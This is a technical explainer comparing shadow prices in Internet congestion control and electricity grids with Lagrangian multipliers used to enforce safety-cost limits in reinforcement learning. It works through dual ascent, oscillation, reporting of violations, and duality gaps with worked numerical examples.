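# Shadow prices in networks and power grids, and what they teach about Lagrangian safety constraints in agent training

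## How a price can hold a limit

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a score called reward, and training strengthens behaviour that scored well. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measured harm, called the constraint cost, below a chosen limit on average. The constraint cost might be the number of times a robot touches a hazard in one run of its task (an episode). A widely used way to enforce the limit is to put a price on the constraint cost. Training subtracts price times cost from the reward, raises the price while the agent is over the limit, and lowers it while the agent is under. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, an idea from eighteenth-century mathematics, so researchers call these methods Lagrangian.

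Two older engineering fields depend on the same mathematical kind of price. On the Internet, computers send data more slowly when they receive signals that a link is congested. In wholesale electricity markets, a full transmission line makes power more expensive at one end than at the other. Engineers have run both systems for decades and have encountered prices that swing, limits that cannot be met at any price, and companies that manipulate prices for profit. Anyone who trains an agent under a limit, or judges how well someone else did, faces versions of the same problems with much less operating experience to draw on. Whether a remedy from one field works in another depends on how similar the underlying systems are, so the shared mathematics comes first.

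### The multiplier and the shadow price

Constrained optimisation means making one quantity as large as possible while keeping another under a limit. Write x for the choice, f(x) for the objective, g(x) for the limited quantity and d for the limit:

maximise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ d

The Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective:

L(x, λ) = f(x) − λ × (g(x) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the price of each unit of g. Once λ is set, any x is allowed, but the price discourages using g. At λ = 0, the best x ignores the limit. As λ rises, the best x uses less of g.

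Suppose that at some price λ the free choice, x*, exactly meets the limit, so that g(x*) = d. Then x* also solves the original problem. Because x* is the best choice at that price, every other x satisfies f(x) − λg(x) ≤ f(x*) − λd, which rearranges to f(x) ≤ f(x*) − λ(d − g(x)). For any x that respects the limit, the subtracted term is zero or positive, so no permitted choice beats x*. This proof works whatever the shapes of f and g, but some problems have no λ at which the free choice exactly meets the limit.

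The shadow price is the value of the multiplier at the optimum. It measures the rate at which the objective improves as the limit is relaxed, which is roughly the gain from relaxing the limit by one unit. If the limit does not constrain the optimum, relaxing it gains nothing and the shadow price is zero. This condition is called complementary slackness and is written λ × (g(x) − d) = 0.

There remains the matter of finding λ. For each λ, let D(λ) be the largest value that L can reach. The right λ is the one that makes D smallest, and the slope of D at any λ is d − g(x), where x is the best choice at that price. Walking downhill on D therefore gives this rule:

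new λ = max(0, λ + η × (g(x) − d))

The number η is the step size. This rule, called dual ascent, raises the multiplier when the limit is exceeded, lowers it when there is slack, and never lets it drop below zero. Papers also call it dual gradient descent, because it minimises D. The rule is convenient because it needs only one measurement, the excess over the limit, and no formula for f. It can therefore work across thousands of computers that have never shared their preferences, or on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can write down.

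### Two senders on one link

In October 1986, throughput on a link between the Berkeley campus and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 400 yards away, fell by a factor of almost a thousand, to 40 bits per second (Low, *Analytical Methods for Network Congestion Control*, 2017). The protocols of the day kept a sender from overloading the receiver but had no effective way to keep senders from overloading the network in between. Two years later, Van Jacobson published a fix that made each sender adapt its rate to the congestion it met. The theory that treats congestion signals as prices followed about a decade later, and a very small example can show most of it.

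Two senders share a link that can carry 10 units of data per second. Each sender's benefit from sending at rate x is log x, the natural logarithm, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The objective is to maximise log x₁ + log x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10. At a price of λ per unit, each sender maximises log x − λx by choosing x = 1/λ. Total demand is then 2/λ, which equals the limit of 10 when λ = 0.2, and each sender transmits 5 units per second.

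That 0.2 is also the shadow price, the rate at which the best total benefit rises with capacity. On a link of capacity c, the best total benefit is 2 log(c/2), whose slope at c = 10 is 2/10. Going from 10 to 11 adds slightly less, 0.19, because the slope falls along the way. Dual ascent finds this price without either sender learning anything about the other. If the price starts at 0.1, each sender sends 10 and demand is twice the capacity. With a step size of 0.005, the price rises to 0.15, then 0.167, then 0.177, and converges to 0.2.

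The same separation works in a network of any size. Chiang (2005), in *Network Utility Maximization*, shows that the Lagrangian splits into one small problem per sender. The only outside information each sender needs is the sum of the prices along its path, and each link needs only the total traffic passing through it.

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) gave the problem its standard form in *Rate control in communication networks*, and Low dates the mathematical understanding of Internet congestion control from Kelly's work. In Kelly's version, each sender chooses a payment and the network divides up the capacity. If both senders offer 1, the price on the example link is 2/10 = 0.2 and each gets 5, as before. If one offers 3 and the other 1, the price is 0.4 and they get 7.5 and 2.5. Kelly and colleagues call such a division proportionally fair because switching to any other feasible division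 would cause total percentage losses, weighted by the payments, at least as large as the total percentage gains, weighted the same way.

In *Optimization Flow Control—I*, Low and Lapsley (1999) let senders choose their rates in response to the network's prices, while each link updates its own price by dual ascent. They proved that the rates approach the optimum if the step size is small enough. The bound on the step size depends on how long the paths are and how many senders share the busiest link. They extended the result to links and senders that update at different times with old information. Karbowski (2002), in *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"*, found the proof of this extension incomplete and proposed a correction.

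Internet routers do not send out a numerical price such as 0.2. Low and Lapsley wrote that their basic algorithm could not run on the Internet because it requires links to send their prices to senders and senders to send their rates to links. Lost packets, growing delay, or marks that routers set in packet headers serve as a cruder congestion price instead. The theory fits existing protocols well in retrospect. In Chiang's account, the Vegas version of TCP (the protocol that governs most Internet transfers) behaves as though its senders had logarithmic benefits like those in the example, and Tahoe, the version with Jacobson's repair, behaves as though its senders' benefits followed an arctangent.

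### A town behind a full line

A town needs 150 MW of electricity. A line that can carry 100 MW brings power from a distant plant at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and a local plant charges $50. The cheapest plan fills the line and takes the other 50 MW locally, at a total of $4,500 an hour. If the line could carry 101 MW, one megawatt would switch from the $50 plant to the $20 plant and the bill would fall to $4,470. The line's shadow price is this $30 saving. The grid operator minimises cost, so the "gain in the objective" here is money saved.

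The locational marginal price (LMP) is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour at a given point on the grid. It is $20 at the distant plant and $50 in the town, where only the local plant can supply an extra megawatt because the line is full. The $30 difference is the line's shadow price. If the town's demand drops to 80 MW, the line has spare capacity, so by complementary slackness its shadow price is zero and the LMP is $20 at both ends.

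When demand is exactly 100 MW, one megawatt less saves $20 and one more costs $50, so any price in between is a valid multiplier. Hedman (2025), in *Summer Tutorial*, works through the same situation with plants at $50 and $60 and notes that the LMP, properly defined, covers decreases in demand as well as increases. The price changed smoothly with capacity in the shared link example, but when power plants make flat offers, a small change in demand can move the price by the full difference between two plants' offers.

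Real grids have loops, and power spreads over every available path according to the physics of the wires. When a line is full, the price at one point can therefore differ from every plant's offer. In Hedman's three-point example, plants at A, B and C offer power at $50, $70 and $100, and the line from A to C is full. To deliver one more megawatt at C without overloading that line, the operator has to cut A by one megawatt and raise B by two. This changes the total cost by −$50 + $140, so the price at C is $90. Other examples in the same tutorial have prices above the highest offer, below the lowest offer, and below zero.

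Operators compute a shift factor for each plant and each constrained line, which is the change in flow on the line per megawatt the plant injects. The congestion part of a plant's price is the sum, over the lines at their limit, of shift factor times shadow price, with the sign reversed. *Congestion Price Component* (Stegmann, Srinivasan Kumar and Craan, 2025), a training course from the New York grid operator, gives a sample hour in which energy costs $72.40 at the reference point. One generator receives $7.19 because its output worsens an overload. Another, whose output relieves two constraints, receives $113.94. Losses on the wires account for a few dollars of each generator's difference from the reference price, and shadow prices account for the rest.

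The idea of electricity prices that vary by place and time goes back to Fred Schweppe and colleagues, whose book *Spot Pricing of Electricity* appeared in 1988. In his 1992 work on contract networks, William Hogan showed how such prices could support tradable rights to transmission capacity.

### An agent that pays for hazard contacts

The third case is formalised as a constrained Markov decision process, a setting that also has roots in telecommunications. Safe reinforcement learning papers cite Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) as the reference for it. The book's publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as minimising delays and losses while maximising throughput. Altman had already studied the Lagrangian approach to these problems in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998).

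A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each next state, a reward r for every step, and a discount factor γ, below 1, that makes later steps count for less. The constrained version adds a cost c for every step and a limit d. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the notation of Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the problem is

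maximise Jʳ(π) subject to Jᶜ(π) ≤ d

where Jʳ is the expected discounted sum of rewards over an episode and Jᶜ the expected discounted sum of costs. With several kinds of cost, each has its own limit and its own multiplier. Many experiments use plain totals in place of discounted ones, such as contacts per episode. Papers also call the limit a budget or a threshold.

The limit applies to an average, so an agent that makes no contacts in half its episodes and 50 in each of the others meets a limit of 25. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) lists stricter forms, including a cap on the probability of an episode with many contacts and a separate limit for every state. Under the standard definition, though, an agent "satisfies its constraint" if its average is within the limit.

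Now the example. An agent's average constraint cost, in hazard contacts per episode, answers the multiplier as

C = 65 − 40λ

and the limit is 25. With no charge the agent makes 65 contacts. At λ = 1 it makes 25, and there the multiplier settles. The numbers are illustrative (no training run produced them), and later sections reuse the same agent.

The formula also gives the reward lost by limiting contacts. An agent that maximises reward minus λ times cost avoids contacts until avoiding the last one loses it λ in reward. Adding up those losses from 65 contacts down to C gives (65 − C)²/80. A limit of 25 therefore loses the agent 20 units of reward, and loosening it to 26 would recover 0.99, close to the shadow price of 1.

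A designer who fixes the penalty in advance can set it too low or too high. With λ = 0.5, the agent makes 45 contacts, which is over the limit. With λ = 1.5, it makes only 5 but loses 45 units of reward, when losing 20 would have been enough to meet the limit. Ray and colleagues object to fixed penalties because nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. They would rather have the designer state the limit and let the algorithm find the penalty.

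The algorithm that finds it alternates between two steps. With the multiplier held still, training improves the policy on a modified reward, r − λc, using any ordinary reinforcement learning method. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes this as training on cost-augmented rewards. Then the multiplier moves:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same alternation, and *CSPO* (2026) describes it as the standard scheme behind many safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The scheme applies the link's rule to hazard contacts instead of traffic.

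With a step size of 0.01 and λ starting at zero, the example agent's first measured cost is 65, which is 40 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.4. The cost falls to 49 and λ rises to 0.64, then to 0.784, covering two-fifths of the remaining distance to 1 each time. *CSPO* points out that the multiplier accumulates violation over the iterations. At 0.01 per unit of excess, it has to collect a total of 100 units (40, then 24, then 14.4, and so on) to climb from 0 to 1, so the agent exceeds the limit while dual ascent finds the price. A larger step size shortens the climb but risks oscillation.

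The formula simplifies how a real agent responds. It assumes that the policy has fully adapted to each multiplier before the next update, and that the response is linear. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the response on eight simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted reward against constraint cost. The slope of such a curve is the shadow price, and it varied greatly between tasks and along a single curve.

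Their results for dual ascent at two commonly used limits, 25 and 10, allow a rough estimate of how much reward is lost by tightening the limit. On a task in which a robot steers to a goal past hazards, the tighter limit reduced average cost from 25.5 to 9.1 and reward from 22.8 to 6.6, or about one unit of reward per unit of cost. On a task in which the robot circles inside a boundary, cost fell from 19.9 to 9.6 but reward did not fall (41.8 against 42.4, well within the spread between runs). Because the effect of a limit varies this much between tasks, readers learn little about how hard a limit was to meet from a paper that reports only that its method "met a limit of 25".

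### Who moves the price, and how often

On the Internet, routers produce the congestion signal and senders react to it within round-trip times. A round trip, in which a packet reaches its destination and the acknowledgement comes back, usually takes a fraction of a second. Each party updates from local information and no one computes the whole solution, but Low shows that in the basic models the system's equilibrium is the optimum of Kelly's problem.

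By contrast, a grid operator's solver takes the plants' offers, the demand and the line ratings, and computes the dispatch and the prices together, about every five minutes in real time. Stegmann and colleagues plot a series of these runs from the early morning of 10 February 2021, when an outage reduced how much power New York could move across its Central-East interface. Congestion spiked at 1:25 and lasted until 1:55, while successive runs adjusted the plants' output to fit the new limit.

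In agent training, the loop usually updates the multiplier once per batch, the set of episodes collected since the last update. Yu and colleagues, for instance, hold it fixed while the policy changes and use the new value at the next iteration. They also explain why simply solving for the right multiplier each time, as on the grid, fails. For a frozen policy with average cost C and limit d, the only part of the Lagrangian that depends on the multiplier λ is λ(d − C). This is linear in λ, so the minimising value jumps from zero if the policy is under the limit to the highest permitted value if it is over. A grid solver avoids this because the dispatch changes inside the same calculation as the price. A batch of episodes contains no record of how the agent would have behaved at another price, so the training loop has to try another price and observe the result.

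The three differ most in when the search for a price takes place. A computer finds the grid's price before the power flows. On a link and in training, the search is live, and the price moves in response to actual excess traffic or hazard contacts. Those contacts hurt nobody in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues were concerned with agents that learn in the real world, where such contacts do hurt people.

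Money changes hands only in the grid, so a generator's owner has reason to consider how its own offer affects the price. In the calculations above, however, every participant is a price-taker, meaning that it treats the price as fixed when deciding what to do.

| | Shared link | Power grid | Agent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Total benefit to senders | Lowest cost of meeting demand | Expected reward |
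| Limited quantity | Traffic on the link | Flow on the line | Average constraint cost |
| Limit in the example | 10 units per second | 100 MW | 25 contacts per episode |
| Price | Congestion price | Line's shadow price, a component of the LMP | Multiplier λ |
| Price in the example | 0.2 | $30/MWh | 1 |
| What responds to the price | Senders' rates | Output of power plants | The policy |
| What sets the price | Routers, through loss, delay or marks | The operator's solver | The training loop |
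| Method | Dual ascent or an approximation to it | Whole problem solved afresh | Dual ascent |
| Rhythm | Within round-trip times | About every five minutes | Once per batch |
| Limit exceeded during the search? | Yes | No, the search precedes the dispatch | Yes |

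## Recognising overshoot and oscillation in a training run

The example agent's contacts fell smoothly from 65 to the limit of 25 because, in its formula, the policy adapts fully to each multiplier before the next update. A real policy adapts only partly, since each batch changes the neural network a little and the multiplier changes again before the behaviour has adjusted to its previous value.

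Suppose that at each update the agent closes only a tenth of the gap between its current cost and the cost that the formula gives for the current multiplier. The step size is still 0.01 and λ starts at zero. The cost drops below 25 at the ninth update, but by then the multiplier has risen to 2.2, more than twice its correct value, so the agent keeps reducing its contacts until it makes only 7.5 at update 15. The multiplier then falls too far, to 0.48, and the cost rises back over the limit to 32.6 at update 31. This agent takes 51 updates to reach and stay within 2.5 contacts of the limit, compared with 6 for the fully adapting agent.

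### The spring equation

Platt and Barr explained such swings in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988). When the state of a neural network and its multiplier change at the same time, their two equations of motion combine into the equation of a mass on a damped spring, which can be seen with just one variable.

Minimise a·x²/2 subject to x = 1. The number a is the curvature of the objective, or how sharply it rises away from its lowest point. The variable x slides downhill on the Lagrangian a·x²/2 + λ(x − 1), while λ climbs at a rate set by the step size α:

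x′ = −a·x − λ

λ′ = α·(x − 1)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ + a·x′ + α·(x − 1) = 0

Here α plays the part of the spring's stiffness and a the part of friction. Solutions in which the gap x − 1 varies as e^(st) must satisfy s² + a·s + α = 0, so

s = (−a ± √(a² − 4α)) / 2

When α is at most a²/4, both roots are real and negative, and from a standing start x approaches 1 without passing it. When α exceeds a²/4, the roots are complex and the system rings. The swings then shrink as e^(−at/2), an expression that does not contain α. Past the threshold, a larger step size therefore packs more swings into the same settling time. With a = 1, and with x and λ both starting at zero:

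| Step size α | First overshoot, as a share of the starting gap | Length of a cycle | Swing left after one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | no cycle | – |
| 0.25 | none | no cycle | – |
| 1 | 16% | 7.3 | 3% |
| 4 | 44% | 3.2 | 20% |
| 25 | 73% | 1.3 | 53% |

In the two rows without overshoot, the gap closes about as fast as it can at 0.25 and takes several times as long at 0.1. Platt and Barr describe the same progression, in which damped oscillation appears and then speeds up as the constraint gets stronger. They add that convergence takes longer, whereas in the one-variable case it only stops getting faster. Their proof that the system settles uses an energy, the sum of the motion and the stretch of the spring, which friction steadily reduces. With a = 0 nothing reduces this energy, so the oscillation continues indefinitely.

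The slowly adapting agent follows the same equation. Its friction is 0.1, the share of the gap the agent closes per update, and its stiffness is 0.1 × 0.01 × 40 = 0.04, which is 16 times the threshold of 0.0025. The row for α = 4 is also at 16 times its threshold, and its overshoot of 44% predicts the agent's first dip fairly well. The agent started 40 contacts above the limit and fell to 17.5 below it.

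### A running total of past violations

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised dual ascent as integral control, a method familiar to control engineers. An integral controller acts on a running total of past error, and the multiplier is such a total because it accumulates the excess from each update. A major advantage is that the multiplier keeps growing under a steady violation until the excess is gone.

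Its weakness is that the total grows whenever the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. The multiplier therefore peaks when the cost gets back to the limit, and the penalty stays near its highest just after the agent has stopped needing it. If the excess follows a cosine wave, its running total follows a sine wave, which peaks a quarter of a cycle later. Stooke and colleagues plot this offset in one of their runs and call it characteristic of badly tuned integral control. In the run above, the multiplier peaked at update 9 and reached its low at update 25, in both cases just after the cost had crossed the limit of 25.

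### What happened in Safety Gym

The runs come from Safety Gym, the simulated robot tasks from Ray and colleagues' 2019 benchmark. A robot crosses an open floor to reach goals, and the simulator counts its contacts with randomly placed hazards, which often lie in its path. Episodes last 1,000 steps. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged machine with 12 joints. Stooke and colleagues trained them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used plain dual ascent as the baseline. In most environments the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly.

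They studied four tasks in detail: PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2 with limits of 50, and DoggoButton1 with limits from 50 to 200. On DoggoGoal2 they varied the step size over several orders of magnitude. As it rose, the cycles became shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but reward fell at the largest step sizes. On DoggoButton1, a step size of 0.1 removed the cost oscillations that remained at 0.001, so the run would have looked successful from the cost curve alone. But the multiplier jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, and the agent ended with a lower reward.

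The cycles shrink as the step size grows, whereas the spring's first overshoot gets larger. The difference probably comes from how the motion starts. In the table above, x starts away from its target. In training, learning also pushes the cost up, because a robot that learns to walk, or to run straight at the goal, makes more contacts. If such a push moves the cost away from the limit at speed w, the spring equation gives a largest excursion of roughly w/√α. Quadrupling the step size then halves both the excursion and the period, which fits the Safety Gym curves.

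Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, found instead that a larger learning rate made plain dual ascent cycle faster but did not change the width of the swings. They used a random problem with five states and five actions, and had to build it so that reward and safety conflicted, because without a conflict the agent meets the limit easily and nothing oscillates. Raising the learning rate is therefore not a dependable cure, though it may look like one on some tasks.

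Plain dual ascent can also settle with little overshoot. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulates a factory that maximises profit under a carbon budget, choosing each day how much to produce and whether to use dirty or clean energy. The multiplier rose from zero and settled at 1.40. Its peak averaged 1.405 over ten runs, less than 1% higher. Average emissions ended at 28.4, below the budget of 31.35.

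This was an easy case. The factory has 18 states and 8 actions, so the learner uses a table of 144 values instead of a neural network, and nothing in the task resembles a robot suddenly learning to run. The policy could plausibly keep up with the price, although Rawat gives no step size for the multiplier, so we can't tell how much of the stability came from updating it slowly. The problem is also small enough to solve exactly, which gives a shadow price of 1.20. The multiplier settled almost 17% above that, so a flat multiplier curve is weak evidence that the price is right.

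The small overshoot also concerns only the multiplier. Emissions had to exceed the budget for it to climb at all.

### Four patterns in the curves

A first overshoot is a single hump in the cost near the start of training, which then returns to the limit and stays there. It is the normal result of starting λ at zero. It does not show that the loop is badly tuned, but it may matter a great deal if the training happens on a physical robot.

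In sustained cycling, the cost peaks repeatedly at regular intervals, and the multiplier follows a quarter-cycle behind. Reward usually rises and falls with the cost, as it did on DoggoButton1, because the agent earns more when it acts less safely. A second run with a different step size is a good check, because the period should change if the feedback loop is causing the oscillation.

In slow settling, the cost stays on one side of the limit for a long time while the multiplier creeps in one direction. At the end of a run, this is easy to confuse with a small permanent violation, but a multiplier that is still climbing has not settled. Reward scale is a common cause, because multiplying every reward by ten makes the correct multiplier ten times larger. On PointGoal1, Stooke and colleagues got the same learning curves from a step size of 0.1 with tenfold rewards as from 0.01 with ordinary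 rewards. A step size copied from another project may therefore be far too small.

Noise is the hardest of the four to rule out. Each batch in these experiments held 104 parallel streams of 128 steps, so only about 13 episodes ended per batch. If contacts vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 25 (an illustrative figure), the batch average has a standard error of about 7, and an unchanged policy can produce a reading of 18 and then one of 32. Smoothing the curve does not help much, because a moving average of pure noise also rises and falls in slow waves. The multiplier drifts too, because it is a running total of the same readings. The quarter-cycle offset between the cost and the multiplier is not evidence against noise, because the update rule produces it whatever makes the cost move.

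Two tests separate noise from cycling. The first compares the saved policies from a supposed peak and trough by running each for a few hundred fresh episodes. With 400 episodes, the standard error in this example drops to 1.25. The second freezes the multiplier for longer than one supposed cycle. If the waves continue, the multiplier is not causing them.

### Why an average hides violations

Suppose the policy swings between 45 contacts in one episode and 5 in the next. The average is 25, which exactly meets the agent's limit, but half of the episodes exceed it by 20. The standard definition of the constraint allows contacts to vary by chance under a single policy. Here the expected number of contacts itself changes, so stopping training at the wrong moment leaves a policy that makes 45 contacts. The swings also reduce reward. The example agent loses 25 units on average when it alternates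 between 45 and 5 contacts, compared with 20 at a steady 25 contacts.

Dual ascent almost automatically keeps the average cost over training near or below the limit. Because the multiplier is a running total, the summed excess over a run cannot exceed the multiplier's net rise divided by the step size. If λ goes from 0 to 2 over 1,000 updates at a step size of 0.01, the average excess is at most 0.2 contacts, however much the cost swung in between. A reported average close to the limit therefore mostly shows that the multiplier did not grow out of control.

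The theoretical literature calls the problem cancellation of errors. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of adding up violations over a run. Weak regret sums the signed differences between cost and limit, so a very cautious episode can offset a dangerous one. Strong regret sums only the positive differences. If the cost alternates between 45 and 5 over 100 episodes and the limit is 25, weak regret is zero and strong regret is 50 × 20 = 1,000. Earlier guarantees for Lagrangian methods covered only weak regret, which the paper attributes to the methods' oscillation rather than to loose proofs.

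Such guarantees do hold for a mixture policy, which picks one of the saved policies at random for each episode, but hardly anyone wants to deploy one. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that a robot runs a single learned policy, so the last policy must itself be safe.

In the 2024 simulations, the plain method scored better than a stabilised variant on weak regret but worse on strong regret, and it kept breaking the limit until the run ended. Müller and colleagues also proved the first bound on strong regret for an efficient algorithm that updates policy and multiplier together. The bound grows as the number of episodes to the power 0.93, so running ten times as many episodes lowers the bound on average violation by only about 15%. Their algorithm did better than this in practice.

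### What to report

The most useful single number is the summed positive violation,

V = Σ max(0, Cₖ − d)

where Cₖ is the average constraint cost measured at update k. Stooke and colleagues computed it for whole training runs and plotted it against final reward, so that a method could not look safe merely by being cautious half the time. It also limits how often things went badly wrong, since no more than V/ε updates can have exceeded the limit by ε or more. The two versions of the example agent show how much depends on leaving out the negative terms:

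| Measure | Policy adapts fully | Policy closes a tenth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum of excess | 100 | 100 |
| Summed positive violation | 100 | 313 |
| Highest multiplier | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Updates until cost stays within 2.5 of the limit | 6 | 51 |

The signed sum is the same because both multipliers end at 1, having started at zero with the same step size.

V is also flawed because it counts noise as violation. An agent exactly at its limit will measure above it about half the time, and with a standard error of 7, this adds an average of 2.8 to V per update. The longest runs in Safety Gym took 40 million steps, or about 3,000 updates, so a perfectly steady agent at its limit could end with a V above 8,000 from noise alone. V can be compared fairly only between runs with the same batch size and length, and it should be reported with the number of episodes behind each reading.

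Three further items cover most of what V does not measure. The size and timing of the largest excess distinguish a bad start from a lasting problem. The final policy needs its own test on fresh episodes, with a standard error, because the last training batch is too small to establish whether the policy meets the limit. The cost and multiplier curves should be plotted separately for each run, because runs with different random seeds oscillate out of step, and averaging five oscillating curves can produce one that looks flat.

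## Checking that a price can hold the limit at all

A run can oscillate because of its step size or because no price makes the agent's average cost equal the limit. The example agent doesn't have the second problem, since its cost falls smoothly through 25 as the price rises. A different agent, with the same limit of 25, might have only two policies worth considering. The risky one earns a return (total reward) of 10 and makes 40 contacts per episode, while the careful one earns 4 and makes 10 contacts.

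At a price of λ, the risky policy is worth 10 − 40λ and the careful one 4 − 10λ. Both are worth 2 at λ = 0.2. The agent always chooses the risky policy below that price and the careful one above it, so its average number of contacts drops from 40 to 10 without passing through 25. An agent that chose between the policies by tossing a coin before each episode would average 25 contacts and a return of 7. But at λ = 0.2 every mixture of the two policies is worth 2, as is each policy alone, so the agent has no reason to prefer this one.

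Dual ascent never settles here. With a step size of 0.01, λ rises from zero to 0.15, then to 0.30, and then alternates between those two values while the contacts alternate between 40 and 10. With a step size of 0.001, λ stays between 0.195 and 0.21, much closer to the right price, but the contacts still alternate between 40 and 10.

Whether a price works depends on which policies lie between the two. Suppose a third policy makes 25 contacts and returns 8. It is the best choice at every price from 0.13 to 0.27, and dual ascent finds it easily. If it returned 6 instead, it would still be the best single policy within the limit, but no price would select it. At a price of 0.2, for instance, its return minus the charge for contacts would be only 1. On a plot of return against contacts, a price can single out a policy where the upper edge bulges outwards. Policies along a straight stretch of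 the edge tie at the same price, and no price selects a policy in a dent.

### Why the best policy is often a mixture

Straight edges are common in constrained decision processes. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Average reward and average cost are weighted sums of these shares, so maximising reward while keeping cost under a limit is a linear program. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable shares form a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. For any fixed multiplier, at least one corner is optimal. But the cost limit cuts through the solid, and the best point within the limit usually lies on the cut, partway along an edge between two corners.

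Dividing each share at such a point by the total for its state gives a single policy with the same average reward and cost. This policy randomises its actions during each episode, so it needs no coin toss beforehand.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the smallest value of D(λ), the function that dual ascent minimises, equals the best return achievable within the limit. The difference between these two values is called the duality gap. In the example, D(λ) is the larger of 10 − 15λ and 4 + 15λ. Its minimum, at λ = 0.2, is 7. The mixture's return is also 7, so the gap is zero. If the agent could not randomise, its best permitted return would be the careful policy's 4 and the gap would be 3.

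Their theorem needs bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets every limit with room to spare. The proof uses the fact that any blend of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable, which makes the best return a concave function of the limit. They also show that the result holds approximately for neural networks. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the error in the occupancy measure is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

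The result can fail when the agent must meet the limit under the worst case in a range of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. Designers who train agents against an uncertain simulator therefore cannot rely on the result.

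Even with a zero gap, an agent trained at the right price can end up with the wrong policy. The same four researchers showed this two years later in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). In their example, an agent patrols a base and two outposts. From the base it must go to one of the outposts, and from an outpost it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each outpost and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It can do this by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step.

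In this task the multipliers are bonuses for time at each outpost, compared with a reward of 1 for time at the base. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent returns to base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one bonus is above 1 and above the other, the agent stays at that outpost forever. If both equal 1, the reward is the same everywhere, so every policy is optimal. These are the correct multipliers, but they can't be used to find the right policy because they don't distinguish it from any other. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread, because constrained problems often need randomised policies, while an ordinary reward always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic.

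### Cycling without friction

Real training changes the policy gradually, but gradual change does not cure the fault. Let p be the probability that the two-policy agent takes the risky policy. The Lagrangian is 4 + 6p − λ(30p − 15). Measured from the solution, with u = p − 0.5 and v = λ − 0.2, it becomes

L = 7 − 30uv

This function is bilinear, meaning that it is a straight line in u when v is fixed and a straight line in v when u is fixed. If the policy climbs its slope and the multiplier descends its own, both at rate h, then

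u′ = −30h·v and v′ = 30h·u, so u″ = −(30h)²·u

This is the equation for a spring without friction, so the variables oscillate forever. In discrete steps, if both variables update simultaneously, u² + v² grows by a factor of 1 + (30h)² at each step, and the path spirals outwards until p reaches 0 or 1. If the multiplier update uses the policy's new value, the oscillation stays bounded for small h but never shrinks.

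Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) show in *ReLOAD* that the outward spiral occurs on the function xy at every positive learning rate. They also trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. In single runs the agent switched between walking normally and lying on the ground, though the average over several random seeds looked stable. This switching didn't occur when the limit was near the top or bottom of the possible range, where one objective dominates and an ordinary reward is nearly enough.

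In these games, only the average over a run is guaranteed to converge, which is why the older guarantees covered mixture policies. Last-iterate convergence means that the final policy itself approaches the solution. Averaging the saved networks' weights can't replace the mixture policy, because the resulting network does not behave like a mixture of their policies.

This suggests a check for a run that cycles, which takes little compute: freezing the multiplier at its average over several cycles and continuing training. If the cost settles near the limit, a fixed multiplier can hold it there, and the cycling comes from the tuning. If the cost settles far to one side of the limit, and a slight change in the multiplier sends it far to the other, a better step size will not help. The plots that Spoor and colleagues made from 25 fixed multipliers take more compute but would show the same problem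 as a jump in cost from one side of the limit to the other.

### Routes that all switch at once

The ARPANET, a forerunner of the Internet, had the same fault. Its switching computers sent all packets for a given destination along one path, and from May 1979 they chose the path with the lowest measured delay, averaged over ten seconds. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) explains how this made traffic swing between paths under heavy load. Suppose two equal links join two halves of a network and most traffic is on link A. The measured delay on A is long, so every computer moves its traffic to link B. Ten seconds later the delay on B is long, and the traffic moves back. At any moment about half the capacity between the two halves is idle.

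Traffic was very sensitive to reported cost. On an average ARPANET link, a cost of four times the normal level drove away more than 90% of the traffic. The delay metric reached that level when a link was about 75% full, and the reported cost of a busy link could be up to 20 times that of an idle one of the same speed.

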